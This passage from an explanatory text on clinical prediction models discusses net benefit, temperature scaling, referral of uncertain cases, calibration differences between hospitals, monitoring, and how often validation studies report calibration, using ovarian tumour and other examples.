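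Suppose a clinic refers patients from the 600-patient set when their predicted probability of malignancy exceeds 0.2. The four upper bins of the malignant table hold 164 patients, of whom 123 have cancer and 41 don't. At this threshold, each false positive subtracts a quarter of what a true positive adds, so the net benefit is $123/600 - 41/600 \times 0.25 = 0.188$. Referring everybody would give a net benefit of $150/600 - 450/600 \times 0.25 = 0.063$. The difference is equivalent to finding about 12 to 13 more cancers per 100 patients with no additional needless referrals.

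Temperature scaling changes this result only through patients who cross the threshold. With a temperature of 1.5, a raw prediction of about 0.12 becomes 0.20, so patients with raw predictions between 0.12 and 0.20 are now above the 0.20 threshold. If there are 20 of them and 5 have cancer, the net benefit rises by $(5 - 15 \times 0.25)/600$, or 0.002. Lowering a prediction from 0.925 to 0.81 corrects a much larger error, but the clinic refers that patient either way. If the threshold were 0.85, the clinic would no longer refer that patient, and raising predictions from 0.12 to 0.20 would not affect any referrals.

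A model can therefore be useful despite clear miscalibration. Sadatsafavi and colleagues developed a model on 1,231 patients to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, and validated it on 1,717 patients from another region. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) was 0.76, so the model predicted about a third too many deaths. Its net benefit was still higher than that of the better default strategy (treating everyone or no one), by 0.017 at a 5% threshold and by 0.015 at 10%. At 2%, where treating nearly everybody is sensible anyway, the gain was only 0.001.

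The six ovarian tumour models that Ledger and colleagues compared differed in calibration but had nearly equal net benefit at the 10% threshold (0.33 or 0.34). They had little room to differ, because referring everybody already scored 0.31 and a perfect model would have scored 0.38, the proportion of malignant tumours. At this threshold, a needless referral counts for only a ninth as much as a cancer found, so even many needless referrals barely change the score. The differences are easier to see in the number of needless referrals avoided. Compared with referring everybody, random forest avoided 28 per 100 patients, ridge regression 21, and both ordinary logistic regression and the badly calibrated support vector machine 23. Without the blood marker CA125 as a predictor, the support vector machine avoided only 16, while XGBoost avoided 25.

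Negative net benefit can be a sign of miscalibration, because a model with moderate calibration never does worse than treating nobody, apart from chance. Zhang and colleagues drew a decision curve, which plots net benefit against the threshold, for each of their four classes. For rapid progression, all six models beat both default strategies at thresholds from about 0.02 to 0.60. For improvement, net benefit was negative at all four cut-offs they examined, and they concluded that the model shouldn't be used to identify that class. If they used the weighted probabilities for this calculation, the overestimation of improvement would explain at least part of the result, and it would be worth repeating the calculation with the recalibrated probabilities.

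### When the classes lead to different treatments

Net benefit for one class is enough only when the decision depends on that class alone. Doctors have more than one decision to make about an ovarian tumour. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) describes how they might use the five probabilities from ADNEX. If the total risk of malignancy is below about 1%, they can watch the tumour without operating. Between there and 10%, a local hospital can operate, and above 10% the patient should go to a cancer centre. There, surgeons may be able to preserve fertility if the tumour is probably borderline, and doctors need to look for the original cancer if it is probably a metastasis.

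One way to evaluate such decisions is to assign a harm value to every combination of treatment and true diagnosis. The values in this table are invented.

| Treatment | Benign | Borderline | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local surgery | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Fertility-sparing surgery at a cancer centre | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Full cancer surgery | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The expected harm of each treatment is the sum of its harms under each diagnosis, each multiplied by the probability of that diagnosis. For a patient with predictions of (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), it is 0.80 for local surgery, 1.05 for fertility-sparing surgery and 3.70 for full surgery, so local surgery looks best. A temperature of 1.5 changes the predictions to (0.72, 0.17, 0.11). The expected harms become about 1.6, 1.2 and 3.4, and fertility-sparing surgery is now the best choice.

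To compare two versions of a model, the evaluator uses each version's probabilities to choose the treatment with the lowest expected harm for every test patient, looks up the harm of that treatment given the true diagnosis, and averages the harms across patients. The choice has no single threshold because it depends on all the probabilities together. Errors in the probabilities matter most for patients whose two best treatments have nearly equal expected harm, so good class-specific diagrams are reassuring but not sufficient. The harm values are a matter of judgement, so the evaluator should agree on them with clinicians and patients before seeing the results, and repeat the calculation with other plausible values.

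### Referring uncertain cases to a doctor

Some clinics want a model to handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a doctor. This requires the model to rank its predictions well, so that its errors are concentrated among the least confident ones. In the companion study, Albzour and Lam found that ranking well and being calibrated, so that predictions made with 0.95 confidence are correct 95% of the time, are separate properties, and a model can have one without the other.

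They classified 917 images of single cervical cells as normal or abnormal, and compared one network with the average of two.

| Result after temperature scaling | One network | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0247 | 0.0339 |
| Share of images handled before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Average error rate over all referral rates | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Abnormal images missed with no referral | 10 | 14 |

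The averaged pair was less well calibrated but much better at ranking its errors last. The contrast between 18.3% and 72.8% is fragile because the position of a single confident error determines each figure. The average error rate is more reliable evidence, and it was lower for the pair in all five folds. However, it weights missed abnormalities and false alarms equally, and the pair missed more abnormal images.

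A clinic that refers a fixed share of patients, such as the least confident 20%, only needs the model to rank patients correctly, while one that refers everyone below a fixed confidence also needs calibrated probabilities. In the ovarian tumour example, a rule of "refer below 0.9" would leave most of the 420 confident benign predictions unreferred, and about 13% of those are wrong. After temperature scaling, a typical patient in this group has a benign probability of 0.87 and is referred. The repair makes the 0.9 cutoff better match the real chance of being correct, but it also greatly increases the doctor's workload.

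With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which patients have the least confident predictions, which it can't do with two. It can also change how patients rank by their probability of one class. Any check of a referral rule should therefore use the recalibrated probabilities.

A model's confidence can also be misleading for a whole class. In the French retinal photographs, RETFound and EfficientNet-B0 identified none of the 270 images with mild disease, and Poyrazer and colleagues report confidences of 0.9 to 1.0 among these failures. No confidence threshold would have sent those patients to a specialist. Referring anyone whose probability of a serious class exceeds a low threshold offers some protection, provided the model estimates that probability realistically.

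### Differences between hospitals

Testing a model at one outside hospital shows only how it performs there. In *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025) studied the total risk of malignancy predicted by ADNEX in 2,489 patients at 17 hospitals. They combined the smallest hospitals to get 14 groups of 38 to 360 patients. The proportion of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72%.

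A single calibration curve for all patients suggests that ADNEX underestimates risk, but it doesn't show how much hospitals differ. Barreñada and colleagues developed three alternatives and recommend two of them for different purposes. The first, for estimating the average curve, fits a spline curve for each hospital, reads off the observed frequency at 100 predicted risks, and combines the hospitals' values at each risk with a random-effects meta-analysis. The second fits one regression model to all hospitals at once and gives each its own curve. It pulls the curves of small hospitals towards the average, which makes them more accurate when data are limited.

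The plots include two kinds of band. The confidence interval shows how precisely the study has estimated the curve for an average hospital, and it narrows as more hospitals join. The prediction interval shows where a new hospital's curve might lie, and it stays wide if hospitals really differ. A hospital considering buying the model needs the prediction interval. In simulations, prediction intervals were often too narrow, especially at predicted risks with few patients, so hospitals may differ more than the plots show. Barreñada and colleagues warn against calling a model well calibrated based on the average curve alone.

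These methods are for yes/no outcomes. A multi-class model needs one such plot per class, and rare classes often have too few cases for a useful plot. At a hospital with 189 patients, the median here, a tumour type that makes up 8% of cases would occur about 15 times. For such a class, only each hospital's O/E ratio is likely to be informative.

### Updating the repair locally and monitoring it

If a frozen repair fails at a new hospital, the hospital can fit its own. It first collects data from local patients with known diagnoses and draws all the class-specific diagrams before changing the model. The number of cases in the rarest class then limits the choice of repair, as it did in development. The Xining hospital had 19 patients who improved, which is enough to apply known class proportions or fit a temperature but not to estimate a separate slope for each class. The locally repaired model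 needs its own test, ideally on patients who arrive after the fitting, because a random split of data from the same period can't show whether calibration changes over time.

A model that starts out well calibrated can also lose its calibration when a scanner, a referral policy or the mix of patients changes. A simple way to monitor this is to compare the observed and expected numbers of cases in each class at regular intervals. Suppose a hospital sees 600 patients a year, and its well-calibrated model predicts 50 borderline tumours among them. The hospital would expect 12 or 13 in a quarter, but anything from about 6 to 19 is compatible with chance, so even a doubling of the true rate would only just stand out. Over a full year, the range narrows relative to the expected count, to between 36 and 64. Hospitals can check common classes quarterly but need a running total over a longer period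 for a rare class.

The histogram of predictions is available sooner because it requires no diagnoses. A sudden change in its shape is a good reason to look for a cause, though it can't prove miscalibration.

Two problems can distort the comparison with outcomes. Hospitals often learn the true diagnosis only for some patients. Most validation studies of ADNEX, for example, included only women who had surgery, so they can't show whether the low risks predicted for women who didn't have surgery were accurate. When a model predicts a future outcome, treatment can also change that outcome. If doctors treat the people at high risk of rapid progression and the treatment works, fewer of them progress, and a correct model will seem to overestimate the risk. Recalibrating it to these results would lower the predictions for the patients who benefit from treatment. The hospital should therefore record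 who received treatment because of the prediction, and account for this before changing the model.

### How often studies report calibration

Published validation studies often omit calibration. A review of ADNEX by Barreñada and colleagues found 47 validation studies with 17,007 tumours. Of these, 34 reported an AUC but only 4 (9%) reported calibration. All four showed a calibration plot, and one also gave the slope and intercept. The predicted risks were close to the observed ones in three studies and slightly too low in the fourth. The reviewers had too few calibration results to combine.

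They rated 57 of the 63 validations in these studies as at high risk of bias, mainly because of small samples, poor handling of missing data and incomplete assessment of performance. On average, the validations met 61% of the applicable items in TRIPOD, a checklist for reporting prediction models.

The evidence for using the model to make decisions was stronger. The reviewers estimated a 95% probability that ADNEX with CA125, used with a 10% threshold, would be useful at a new hospital. That calculation requires only sensitivity, specificity and the proportion of malignant tumours, so the result supports using the 10% threshold for referral but doesn't show that the exact probabilities a doctor might quote to a patient are accurate.

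TRIPOD+AI, which replaced the original checklist in 2024, covers both regression and machine learning and has 27 items. Authors must specify the measures and plots they used to evaluate performance, including calibration, and report the results with confidence intervals. If they corrected for class imbalance, they must explain why and how, and describe any recalibration that followed. They must also report any model updates and the updated model's performance. The checklist sets no minimum standard for calibration and doesn't specifically require a diagram for each class. Zhang and colleagues state that they followed it, yet their main text summarises 24 combinations of model and class as a single range of slopes. Papers on multi-class models should include the binned table and diagram for every class, before and after recalibration, at least in a supplement.
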